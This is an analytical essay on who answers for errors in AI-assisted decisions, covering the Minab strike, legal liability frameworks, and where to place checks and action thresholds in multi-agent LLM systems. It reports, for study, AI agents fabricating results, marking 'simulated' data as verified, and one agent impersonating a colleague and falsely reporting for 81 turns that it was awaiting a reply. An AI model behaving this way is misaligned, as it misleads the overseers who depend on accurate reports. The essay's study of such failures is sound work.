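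People are usually answerable for an error if they had a duty to prevent it, could have known about it and could have stopped it. Measures of causal contribution, such as Shapley shares, leave out duties and knowledge. Answering for an error can mean owing compensation or deserving punishment. An employer may owe compensation for a clerk's honest mistake even though neither of them deserves punishment.

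### Four answers to the question of Minab

Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who gather intelligence and study satellite images. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* reports that an early internal US investigation reached the same conclusion, calling the misidentification a "common – but sometimes devastating – human error in wartime". Software can't pay compensation or stand trial, so people always have to answer for what it does. Blaming human error fairly rebuts the idea that a chatbot chose the school by itself, but it leaves open whether the people who answer should be those who neglected the record, approved the target, set the pace or designed the tool.

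Völkerrechtsblog also objects that human error is hard to separate from software that shapes how people handle intelligence. Later reporting supports this. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) relays a Bloomberg investigation in which officials said that some users had expected Maven to flag stale records, though it is not clear why. A reviewer who skipped a check because of that expectation made a human error that would not have happened without the software.

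In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, law professor Rebecca Crootof (2026) faults the Pentagon's process for choosing targets and argues that the military gave up the means it had to prevent such strikes. A study of more than 2,000 incidents had found that misidentification caused half of the civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. Under the 2022 plan for limiting civilian harm, the Pentagon hired about 166 people to reduce such mistakes. Torpey reports that these teams later shrank to fewer than 20 people, and that Central Command's team shrank from ten to one. No member of those teams reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

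This argument explains more of the failure than the others because the process determined who checked the record, what information they had and how much time they were given. But no one has proven that the missing staff would have caught the error, and blaming a process can leave no one accountable unless the blame extends to the people who designed it, cut its staff or kept using it after warnings.

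Palantir's defence is that the military supplied the data. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and two people familiar with its contracts said the government keeps primary responsibility for the data's quality. Palantir is convincing about the data, since it did not write the entry. But its claim about deficiencies describes what it had agreed to do, and a contract between a supplier and an army can't settle what either owes to the people in the building. Palantir's responsibility depends largely on whether it knew what users expected of Maven. It was well placed to find out, because it employs several former senior officers, some with high-level clearances at Central Command's headquarters.

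After the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. Torpey says they have already caught some anomalies. The features show that such a check was technically possible and took less than seven months to add, but they do not prove that the company was at fault earlier. American courts generally refuse to treat a repair made after an accident as evidence of negligence, partly because doing so would discourage repairs.

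Some critics think suppliers bear responsibility simply for providing a fast tool without such checks. Elke Schwarz, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, told the BBC that the emphasis on speed and scale leaves "very little time for meaningful verification", as MyJoyOnline reports. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites former officials who say that the systems largely worked as programmed but the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. If so, "it worked as programmed" is a poor defence, because even a tool that works perfectly can be unsuitable for a customer with too few reviewers.

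But the Pentagon, as the customer, decides how many reviewers to employ and how many targets to hit in a day. The administration had demanded an overwhelming opening assault. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". The entry had also gone uncorrected for years before the rush began. Palantir's responsibility therefore looks secondary to the Pentagon's, unless the company turns out to have encouraged users to rely on Maven for checks it didn't make.

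The United States has not publicly accounted for the strike. In March, President Trump said he thought Iran had done it, and more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth what part Maven had played. The Pentagon has not publicly answered them, citing the investigation. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) points out that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit or a public accounting after grave civilian harm. Within weeks of the strike, the Pentagon made Maven a formal "program of record", which has long-term status.

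### The nearest human, and the problem of many hands

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that blame can wrongly fall on the human operator of an automated system when that person had little real control but was the last to touch the controls. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the system and its makers, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

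One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Much of the public discussion was about the pilots' mistakes, but automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and then returned control to them when the sensors failed.

The operator can be at fault too, as when an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The car's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian, and Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at a phone. US accident investigators blamed Vasquez's inattention first, but also Uber's failure to supervise its drivers or guard against complacency.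 Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber bore no criminal liability, and Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Vasquez deserved some blame, but was the only one to face a criminal charge, even though Uber had made the failure much more likely.

The officer who approved the Minab target could end up in a moral crumple zone. If that officer had only a few minutes, an old entry and a matching recommendation from Maven, signing made them responsible for a decision they had little control over. Grigorev, who approved the command that deleted his DataTalks.Club platform, had most of the control, because he had also combined the two projects and turned off the agent's requests for permission. Responsibility should depend on what the person could have seen and changed, which a rule requiring "a human in the loop" does not establish.

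In 1980 the political philosopher Dennis Thompson described an older difficulty, which he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. At Minab, the 2019 analyst recorded the change, the lawyers reviewed the information in the database, and the planners used the official list. Each could say, perhaps truthfully, that they had done their job. The two problems can occur together, because an organisation that cannot divide blame among many people is under pressure to blame one person.

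Thompson held that officials can still answer for what they knew, could have learned or failed to set up. Whoever decided not to link the analyst's tool to the target database, or knew the link was missing and left it that way, had more power over the outcome than most of those who handled the target on the day.

### The duty to verify a target

The law of armed conflict puts the duty to verify a target on the attacker. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is not civilian. Feasible means practicable in the circumstances, so planners have to do more to verify a building they have had on file for years than soldiers do to verify a truck speeding towards a checkpoint. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

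Lawyers judge a decision to attack by what the attacker knew or could reasonably have found out at the time. Commanders who make every feasible check and still hit a school have broken no rule. In *When Intelligence Fails* (2026), Orenstein argues that Minab was not such a case. In a passage quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab Revisited* (2026), Orenstein treats the failure to keep intelligence on a fixed site current and verified as itself a violation of Article 57, even if the officers honestly believed the old entry.

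The UN's fact-finding mission went further in September. Torpey quotes its finding that the United States "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target and acted recklessly. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe this was a war crime. That standard is much lower than the proof a criminal court would need. Lawyers also disagree about whether recklessness is enough for the crime. Some international judges have accepted it, but the International Criminal Court's statute normally requires intent and knowledge. Neither the United States nor Iran belongs to that court.

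Crootof accepts that criminal law should not punish honest mistakes, but objects that this leaves a gap. If no one acted wilfully, no one is guilty of a war crime, and if the state broke no rule, it owes nothing under the law of state responsibility. Orenstein's reading narrows the gap, because a careless failure to verify would break a rule. In practice, this reading hardly helps the victims, who have no obvious court where they can bring a claim.

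After the US Navy shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, relatives of some passengers sued the government and the companies that made the ship's Aegis combat system. A US appeals court dismissed all the claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992) because American law bars suits over combat. This protection covered the system's makers as well as the navy. In 1996 the United States agreed to make a voluntary payment of $61.8 million to the families, without admitting liability.

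Crootof proposes a way to compensate civilians for accidents in war without anyone having to prove a crime. It would give families some redress and formal recognition, and Crootof expects it to give the military a reason to take more care. The financial incentive would probably be weak. The 1996 settlement paid $300,000 for each wage earner killed. At that rate, 156 deaths would cost about $47 million, less than 0.01 per cent of the Pentagon's yearly budget. Having to investigate each claim and publish the result might have a larger effect.

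### Suppliers, modifiers and users under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act specifies who has which duties for civilian AI systems. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" uses, which include deciding whether to grant, reduce or reclaim public benefits. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes.

The provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, must manage its risks, test its accuracy, make it keep logs and write instructions for its use. It must also design the system so that people can oversee it, and the Act specifically mentions that these overseers need to be aware of automation bias. The deployer, which uses the system, must follow the instructions, appoint overseers with the training and authority to intervene, and ensure that any input data it controls is relevant. The Act did not cover Palantir and the Pentagon, but if it had,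 they would presumably have argued about the duty over input data.

A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or puts its own name on one, becomes the provider and takes over the provider's duties. So does a company that turns a general chatbot into a tool for deciding benefit claims. The original developer must normally still give the new provider the information it needs, unless the developer had clearly ruled out such a use. This transfer of duties prevents a company from changing a product and then blaming the maker, but the parties may disagree about whether a change was substantial.

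The Act's bans on certain uses took effect in February 2025, and its duties for the makers of general-purpose models in August 2025. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026 for listed uses such as benefits decisions, and from August 2027 for AI built into products that have their own safety laws, such as lifts. In 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028.

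Even then, the Act might not cover schemes like Robodebt or MiDAS, because its definition of AI leaves out programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people. The Act also provides for fines rather than compensation. The European Commission had proposed a separate law to make it easier to sue over negligent use of AI, but withdrew it in 2025, so those claims depend on national law.

### What the Product Liability Directive changes

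Under product liability, an injured person must prove that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Europe's 1985 rules were unclear about whether software counted as a product. The new Product Liability Directive expressly includes software, whether it runs on a device or over the internet, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026.

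The maker remains liable for defects that arise after the sale because of its updates, the way its software learns, or its failure to provide safety updates. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control counts as the maker of the new version. If two companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from either. The court can order a company to disclose evidence, and presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or its causal link to the harm, provided the victim shows that it is likely. These presumptions matter for AI because the victim may have only the final output as evidence.

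The directive would still not cover most failures like those in the best-known cases. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss, so a person who paid a false debt could not use it to recover the money. Only individuals can claim, and the directive excludes data used for professional purposes, so PocketOS would have had no claim for its booking database.

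Courts will also have to decide when bad advice from software makes the software a defective product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered a case in which an Austrian newspaper columnist advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a painful reaction. The court held that the error did not make the printed newspaper a defective product, and information is likewise not a product under the new directive. A program that generates a false medical finding is different, because the software itself can be defective.

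### An airline's chatbot and a credit score

Organisations have had little success in blaming the system itself. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ruled on one such attempt in February 2024, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. A chatbot on the airline's website had told Jake Moffatt, who was travelling after his grandmother's death, that he could claim a reduced fare after buying his ticket. The airline's policy, on another page, did not allow this. Air Canada argued, as the tribunal understood it, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

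The chatbot decision does not bind other courts, and the chain was short, since one company ran the chatbot and refused the refund. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a longer chain in December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after Schufa, a German credit agency, calculated her credit score. Schufa argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision under data protection law if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the duty to explain the score would have fallen on the lender, which did not know how Schufa had calculated it. The ruling concerned personal data and doesn't make every supplier of analysis liable for what its customers do, but its reasoning would apply to any step whose output the next step merely adopts.

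### Who pays, and what they then do

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should often fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Suppose a benefits agency uses a supplier's program to send 10,000 debt notices a year, of which 500 are false, and each false notice costs its recipient €2,000, for a total of €1 million. The supplier could prevent 400 of the false notices, and €800,000 of harm, by adding a check that costs €100,000 a year. The agency's clerks could prevent the same number for €300,000, so Calabresi's argument would favor placing the cost of those 400 notices on the supplier.

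| Who bears the loss | What each would save by preventing the 400 false notices | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients only | Nothing for the agency or the supplier | No check |
| Agency | €800,000 | Clerks check, or the agency pays the supplier to add its check |
| Supplier | €800,000 | Supplier adds the check |
| Agency and supplier, half each | €400,000 | Supplier probably adds the check |
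| Ten organisations, a tenth each | €80,000 | No check, unless they agree to share the cost |

Making the acting organisation pay is simple, because the victim knows who sent the notice. It also gives that organisation a reason to question its suppliers and demand records from them. If the blame instead falls on an individual employee who approves the notices, that person may reject too many, collect signatures for protection or hide mistakes, and still have no power to improve the data.

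Making the party that could have caught the error at the lowest cost pay for the harm puts liability where it does the most good, but a court has to work out afterwards which party that was. The rule can also backfire if courts consider only who already had the means to catch the error. A supplier that added a check for stale records would then be easier to blame when it missed a stale record, so it might prefer not to add the check. Courts can avoid this by asking who could have built the check at reasonable cost, whether or not they did.

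Shared liability protects victims when nobody can reconstruct the chain, especially if a victim can claim the whole sum from any one party. It also encourages companies to choose partners who can pay and to keep evidence of what they passed on. But a rich company may have to pay for an error it contributed little to, and small shares can leave nobody with enough reason to act, as in the last row of the table.

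These rules can work together. The organisation that acted could pay the victim at once, then recover some or all of the money from whichever supplier could have caught the error more cheaply. The person with the false debt would not have to investigate the chain. That work would fall to the organisations that hold the contracts and logs. In war, the law protects both the military and its contractors from most claims, so the incentives are closest to those in the table's first row.

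## Where to place checks, and when to hold back action

A check is useful if it can reveal an error while there is still time to stop the action. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues looked for chances to catch errors in 95 failed runs by six systems of cooperating AI agents. The agents were answering research questions or writing programs, and most of the runs came from the Who&When dataset. For each run, an AI model (Claude) followed a written protocol to find the earliest error that led to the failure, the places where agents reused that error, and the point where the failure became visible.

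### Five hops from the error to the failure

In the Who&When runs, the median error occurred 18 per cent of the way through, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was two-thirds of the run. Agents reused the error a median of five times in between, and each reuse counts as a hop. For example, an agent might write a wrong date into its plan, and a second agent might search for that date and report the results to a third.

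About 42 per cent of the original errors were bad decisions by an agent that had adequate information. Another 26 per cent were fabrications, such as the result of a lookup the agent never performed. In 11 per cent, an agent misread or dropped something it had observed. In ten runs, a managing agent garbled the task or replaced it with another before passing it on, so the other agents never saw the real question.

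In 68 runs (72 per cent), the record contained evidence against the error before the failure became visible, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41, an agent received the evidence but never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response completely removed the error. Typically, an agent stuck in a loop changed its next action but kept the false assumption behind it, so the loop came back in a different form.

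These figures suggest that a check could have exposed many of these errors using only information the agents already had. They don't show how often agents ignore evidence in general, because the sample included only failed runs. If an agent had read the evidence and corrected itself, its run might have succeeded and been left out of the sample.

Claude also judged which checks could have caught each error, and which one would have done so most directly.

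| Check | Could have caught the error | Most direct check |
|---|---|---|
| Independent AI reviewer that reads the unused evidence | 74% | 11 runs |
| Fixed statement of the task and its limits | 67% | 17 runs |
| Rechecking beliefs against the outside world | 43% | 17 runs |
| Rule for stopping when stuck | 40% | 14 runs |
| Recorded source for every stored fact | 38% | 20 runs |
| Human review | 33% | None |
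| Tests with known answers | 21% | 8 runs |

Nobody reran the agents with these checks in place, so the percentages are estimates of what might have worked. They also don't account for false alarms, so a reviewer that objected to everything would have scored 100 per cent.

Returning the agents to an earlier saved state would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, the error was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agents would probably have repeated it.

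### Comparing a claim with its source, or with the world

The simplest check is to compare a claim with the document it came from. This works best right after an agent reads the document, while the claim still resembles the original. Singh and Pawar's comparison program caught 92 per cent of the false figures in the first agent's text but only about two-thirds in the last agent's.

This check cannot detect an error in the source. For example, a program that compared the Minab target list with the official database would have found a perfect match. Matching words and numbers also doesn't reveal an overstatement. The checker needs access to the source too, and American analysts never had that access in Curveball's case before the war.

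Checking the actual state of a system, rather than an agent's record of it, can catch errors that are already in the record. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A reviewer reading the agent's notes would have concluded that it had asked Alex, and could have found the error only by checking the chat system to see who had received the message.

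Checking the current facts usually takes more work than comparing documents, because someone has to order a new satellite image or phone an employer. It therefore makes sense to save these checks for facts that an action depends on and that may have changed since someone last confirmed them.

### Keeping the source and the probability out of the prose

AI models often change how certain a sentence sounds when they rewrite it. A report can protect its doubts by putting them in separate fields, which a program copies from one step to the next without rewriting them. For the Chinese ship, such a record might have looked like this (the entries are invented):

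| Field | Entry | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The cargo includes parts for a nuclear weapons programme | |
| Source | One line of the ship's manifest | Nobody has inspected the hold |
| Last confirmed | Date of the manifest | The information may be out of date |
| Produced by | Chatbot, from an analyst's question | A person may not have checked the reasoning |
| Likelihood | 30 per cent | The claim is probably false |
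| Analytic confidence | Low | New evidence could change the estimate a great deal |
| Shared origins | Same manifest as two other reports | Three reports are only one source |

Wang and colleagues found that a recorded source was the most direct check more often than any other, mainly because many of the errors were fabrications. If a system requires a source for every fact it stores, an agent can't simply invent a fact and pass it on. But the agent could attach a real document that doesn't support the claim, and a program that only checks whether the source field is filled in would accept it. Somebody still has to check the document against the claim, at least for a sample of claims.

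The likelihood field is only as reliable as the calibration of whoever fills it in. If an analyst's "90 per cent" claims prove true 70 per cent of the time, copying the figure unchanged preserves the mistake. The figure must also change when a later step adds an uncertain inference. A report that keeps "80 per cent" through four such steps is still layering, because it leaves out the uncertainty each step added.

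The recipient may also ignore the fields. In the experiments with copied reports, some models gave three copies of a report as much weight as three separate reports, even with a note that the copies shared a source. It is safer to have an ordinary program enforce the important rules, such as counting reports with the same origin only once, or blocking a strike if nobody has confirmed the target within a set number of days.

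### When two models make the same mistake

An independent second source is one of the best protections against a false claim, but it must have its own access to the facts. If a claim about a ship's cargo comes from the manifest, a customs officer who has opened the containers counts as a second source, but another agency's report based on the same manifest does not. Two reports can share a source without anyone noticing, because the sender may hide where a report came from, as allied intelligence services did before the Iraq war.

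Asking a second AI model instead takes seconds and may catch a slip in reasoning, but if that model reads the same text, it adds no new evidence about the ship. The second model is also likely to make some of the same mistakes, even if a different company developed it.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent for random picks among the wrong answers. In a larger set of 349 models and harder questions, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Having the same developer made a difference of only 2 to 7 percentage points after the researchers allowed for other factors. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, so better models won't necessarily solve the problem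 of shared errors.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. On the 319 items where all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time. By the formula that Bara applied to correlated reports, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The panel scored 72.0 per cent, barely more than the 71.8 per cent that its best model scored alone.

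Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences that most people happened to read differently. But Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, also found shared errors on questions with clear answers, which makes the result more worrying for factual questions. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and all 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2 per cent). The models Chen tested also all failed on 7.9 per cent of coding problems and on 12.7 per cent of science questions that required a written answer. Voting among models cannot produce the right answer if none of them gives it. A few of these failures could come from a wrong answer key or a mistake in automatic grading, which would make every model look wrong at once.

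Chen also found that the average correlation between pairs of models does not reliably predict how often all of them fail together. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations predicted that all 67 models would fail on 2.3 per cent of the mathematics problems, less than half the actual rate. An organisation that wants to know how often its reviewers will all miss the same error has to test the whole group on questions with known answers.

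Forecasts seem to have the same problem. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77. Earlier research on human forecasters found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.77, three models are equivalent to only about 1.2 independent forecasters.

The effect on a gate depends on how often two reviewers miss the same error. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this. If the reviewers accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of false claims, and their mistakes have a correlation of *ρ*, the share that both accept is:

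*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If one reviewer accepts 10 per cent of false claims and another accepts 5 per cent, 0.5 per cent will get past both when their mistakes are independent. But if the weaker reviewer accepts every false claim that the better one accepts, 5 per cent will get past both, so adding the weaker reviewer catches no more false claims.

Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 open models on five sets of claims. As well as using the models' written answers, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect from a model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. With one kind of probe, the average correlation between two models' mistakes was 0.36 if they belonged to the same family and 0.26 if they didn't. If two reviewers each accept 10 per cent of false claims, the formula predicts that both will accept 4.2 per cent of false claims at the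 first correlation and 3.3 per cent at the second, so choosing a different family lowers the rate by about one percentage point. The actual rates in the study were 9.8 per cent within families and 8.9 per cent across them, and another kind of probe showed a slight difference in the opposite direction.

The researchers also propose a way to expose some shared errors without knowing the right answers. A checker separately asks each model about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both models accept both statements, they share an error. Using the models' written answers, this check exposed between 30 and 78 per cent of shared errors, depending on the setup, after the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer "yes". The check misses consistent errors, such as when a model accepts "61 is larger than 72" and rejects "61 is smaller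 than 72".

Giving the reviewer different information may help more than choosing a model from a different developer. The reviewer in Wang and colleagues' table scored 74 per cent because it was supposed to read evidence that the other agents had not used. A second copy of the same model, given the original invoice, might catch more errors than a rival company's best model given only a summary. The studies of shared errors haven't tested this, since they gave all the models the same questions.

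### What a human reviewer adds

People tend to make different mistakes from one another. In Kohli's study, the human annotators together were equivalent to 5.8 independent votes, more than twice as many as the AI panel. The comparison somewhat favours the humans, because other humans decided which answers were correct, but it is still a good reason to have a person review important findings, especially someone who knows something the model doesn't.

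Automation bias can waste this advantage, since a reviewer who copies the model's answer also copies its mistakes. Asking reviewers to record their own answer before they see the model's would prevent simple copying. But this takes longer than approving a recommendation, and commanders may not allow the time. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics similarly warned that people may be unable to keep up with AI targeting (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

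Claude judged that human review could have caught only a third of the errors in the 95 runs and was never the most direct check. The agents worked in a closed environment with no people involved, so this is probably weak evidence of what a trained officer who could recognise a school would catch. It does suggest that people shouldn't spend time on checks a program could do more reliably, such as comparing two numbers.

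### A gate that raises 67 flags

Every gate also stops some sound findings. Suppose a system produces 1,000 findings, of which 20 are wrong. A gate catches 90 per cent of the wrong ones (18) but also flags 5 per cent of the 980 sound ones (49). Only 18 of its 67 flags (27 per cent) mark real errors. If each flag takes half an hour to investigate, reviewers spend about 34 hours, or nearly two hours for every error they find.

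Only two of the 933 findings that pass the gate are wrong, so the error rate falls from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent.

The same gate looks much better or worse depending on how common errors are:

| Wrong findings per 1,000 | Flags | Share of flags that are real errors | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52 | 3% | 0.2 |
| 20 | 67 | 27% | 2 |
| 200 | 220 | 82% | 20 |

As a system improves, its reviewers see fewer real errors but almost as many false alarms. In the top row, they would investigate nearly 30 flags for each real error, and might well start dismissing flags without looking. If reviewers dismiss half of the real errors a gate flags, the gate stops 45 per cent of errors instead of 90. An organisation can measure this by adding findings it knows to be wrong and counting how many the reviewers stop.

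Putting this gate at every hand-off could also flag many more sound findings. With five hand-offs and independent false alarms, about 23 per cent of sound findings (1 − 0.95⁵), or 222 of the 980, would be flagged at least once. If the gates were copies of one program checking the same thing each time, they would flag the same 49 sound findings, but would also miss the same errors. It is usually better to put a simple comparison immediately after the source, where errors are easiest to see, and a more thorough check just before the action.

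A gate also needs a rule for what happens when something breaks. In 26 of the 58 Who&When failures by hand-designed teams, the AI provider's content filter stopped the agent in charge. In 25 of these, the surrounding program then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Sending a payment when the checking program has crashed would be the same kind of mistake. It is usually safer to hold the finding and report that the check didn't finish.

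### How probable a finding must be before acting

Even a good gate leaves some doubt, so somebody has to decide how much is acceptable. Let *p* be the probability that the finding is right. Let *B* be how much better it is to act than not to act if the finding is right, and *C* how much worse it is to act if the finding is wrong. On average, acting gains *pB* and loses (1 − *p*)*C*, so it is worthwhile only if:

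*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*

Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*B* + *C*) > *C*, and dividing by *B* + *C* gives the threshold:

*p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*)

If the loss from a mistake (*C*) equals the gain from a success (*B*), the threshold is 50 per cent. It rises to 75 per cent if *C* is 3 times *B*, and to 20/21, or about 95 per cent, if *C* is 20 times *B*. A benefits agency might face that last ratio if it recovers €500 from a real overpayment but a false demand costs an innocent person €10,000 in lost rent, legal fees and distress.

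Michigan's automatic fraud findings fell far short of almost any sensible threshold for action. The state's first review found that 20,965 of 22,427 were wrong. Acting on them could have been worthwhile only if the benefit of catching one real fraud was more than 14 times the harm of one false accusation.

The threshold also shows why layering is dangerous. If a conclusion depends on four independent claims that are each 80 per cent likely, an analyst who layers them reports the conclusion as 80 per cent likely instead of 41. When *C* is 3 times *B*, a commander should act at 80 per cent but not at 41.

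Further checks can still be useful when findings clear the threshold. In the example with 1,000 findings, 98 per cent are right before any checks, which is above the 95 per cent threshold. Acting on all of them is better than acting on none, but using the gate is better still. The table gives the total value of each policy in units of *B*, before subtracting the cost of the gate and the reviews.

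| Policy | If *C* = *B* | If *C* = 20*B* |
|---|---|---|
| Act on all 1,000 findings | 960 | 580 |
| Drop the 67 flagged findings and act on the rest | 929 | 891 |
| Review the 67, then act on every finding not found wrong | 978 | 940 |

If mistakes do little damage, dropping the flagged findings does more harm than good, because it discards 49 sound findings to avoid 18 errors. Dropping them is worthwhile only when *C* is more than about 2.7 times *B* (49/18). Reviewing the flagged findings gives the best total in both columns if the reviewers make no mistakes, but it requires 67 reviews. If *C* equals *B*, reviewing is better than acting on everything only if each review takes effort worth less than about a quarter of *B*.

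A good objection to using this formula as it stands is that it adds up gains and losses that may belong to different people. An agency gets the money it recovers, but the person with a false debt bears most of the harm, so an agency that counts only its own losses will set *C* too low. Some losses also can't be priced, and a favourable ratio of *B* to *C* doesn't remove an attacker's legal duty to verify a target.

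The formula also uses the likelihood of a finding but not analytic confidence. If the choice is between acting now and never acting, confidence makes no difference. But if there is time for another check, it is more useful when confidence is low, because one new fact could bring the likelihood well below the threshold.

### Actions that can be undone, staged or delayed

When it is hard to raise *p*, it may be easier to lower *C*. If an organisation can reverse an action, a mistake may cost only a little embarrassment and some staff time. But someone has to notice it first. If *R* is the cost of a mistake that gets reversed and *q* is the chance that someone notices in time, the average cost of a mistake is:

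*qR* + (1 − *q*)*C*

Suppose *C* is 20 times *B* and *R* is equal to *B*. If people notice 90 per cent of mistakes in time, the average cost of a mistake is 2.9 times *B*, and the threshold for acting falls from 95 to 74 per cent. The threshold is 91 per cent if they notice half, and almost 95 per cent if they notice only a tenth. The false debts in Michigan and Australia were reversible in principle, but the governments took years to refund many of them. Systems that rely on reversal should therefore tell the affected person what happened, why, and how to object, before the harm becomes permanent.

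An organisation can also start with a smaller action. A navy that suspects a ship can follow it while someone looks for better evidence. Following and boarding each require a different probability that the ship is guilty. If the loss from following an innocent ship is a fifth of the gain from following a guilty one, following is worthwhile at any probability above about 17 per cent. Boarding might require 95 per cent. A commander who thinks a report is 60 per cent likely to be true should then follow the ship but not board it.

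Bayes' rule shows how strong the evidence would have to be before the commander boarded. A probability of 60 per cent means odds of 3 to 2, while the threshold of 20/21 means odds of 20 to 1. To raise the odds that far, new evidence would have to be more than 13 times as likely if the ship is guilty as if it is innocent. An inspection of the hold could easily provide evidence that strong.

Staging can create a risk of its own, because people may treat the earlier steps as a commitment. Once aircraft are in the air, a commander might feel they need a reason to turn back, even though the evidence is no better than before. It would help to decide in advance what people must find at each stage before starting the next.

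The main cost of waiting is that the opportunity may disappear. Suppose a further check would settle the question, but there is a chance *d* that by then it will be too late to act. Waiting is then worth *p*(1 − *d*)*B* on average, while acting at once is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*. Waiting is better if:

*d* < (1 − *p*)*C*/(*pB*)

If *p* is 98 per cent and *C* is 20 times *B*, the right-hand side is 0.41. Even when a finding is very probably right, then, waiting is better unless the chance of losing the opportunity is above 41 per cent. If *p* is 99.5 per cent, waiting is better only if that chance is below about 10 per cent. These figures assume that the check is always right and has no other drawbacks, so a slow or unreliable check would justify less waiting.

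The answer varies greatly between cases. A crew defending a ship against an incoming missile has seconds, and *d* is close to 1. A building that has stood for years will almost certainly be there tomorrow. Attacking it on the first day of a war may have some value because of surprise, but planners can check fixed buildings long before then. For a database, a 48-hour delay before deletion costs little more than two days of storage.

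Holding back can also cause harm. If a benefits office suspends someone's payments while it investigates, that person may be unable to pay rent, even if the investigation later clears them. The suspension is itself an action with its own *C*, so the office should keep paying unless the evidence is strong enough to justify stopping.

### Rules for AI-generated intelligence

Public US rules deal more with disclosing the use of AI than with how accurate a finding must be. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, has a general directive on sources, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*. A related standard from December 2024, ICS 206-01, covers open-source intelligence. Federal News Network reports that it includes instructions for officers on citing AI-generated reporting and generative AI. The standard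 is unclassified, so universities and companies can teach it, which they couldn't do with the non-public document it replaced.

Such a citation is most useful if it lets the reader repeat the check. An unofficial guide to the standard by Pangea Research makes this point in comparing public and commercial information. Anyone can look up a news article, but checking a commercial satellite image may require a paid subscription, and the citation should make that clear. A chatbot's answer is harder still to check, because the same question may produce a different answer the next day.

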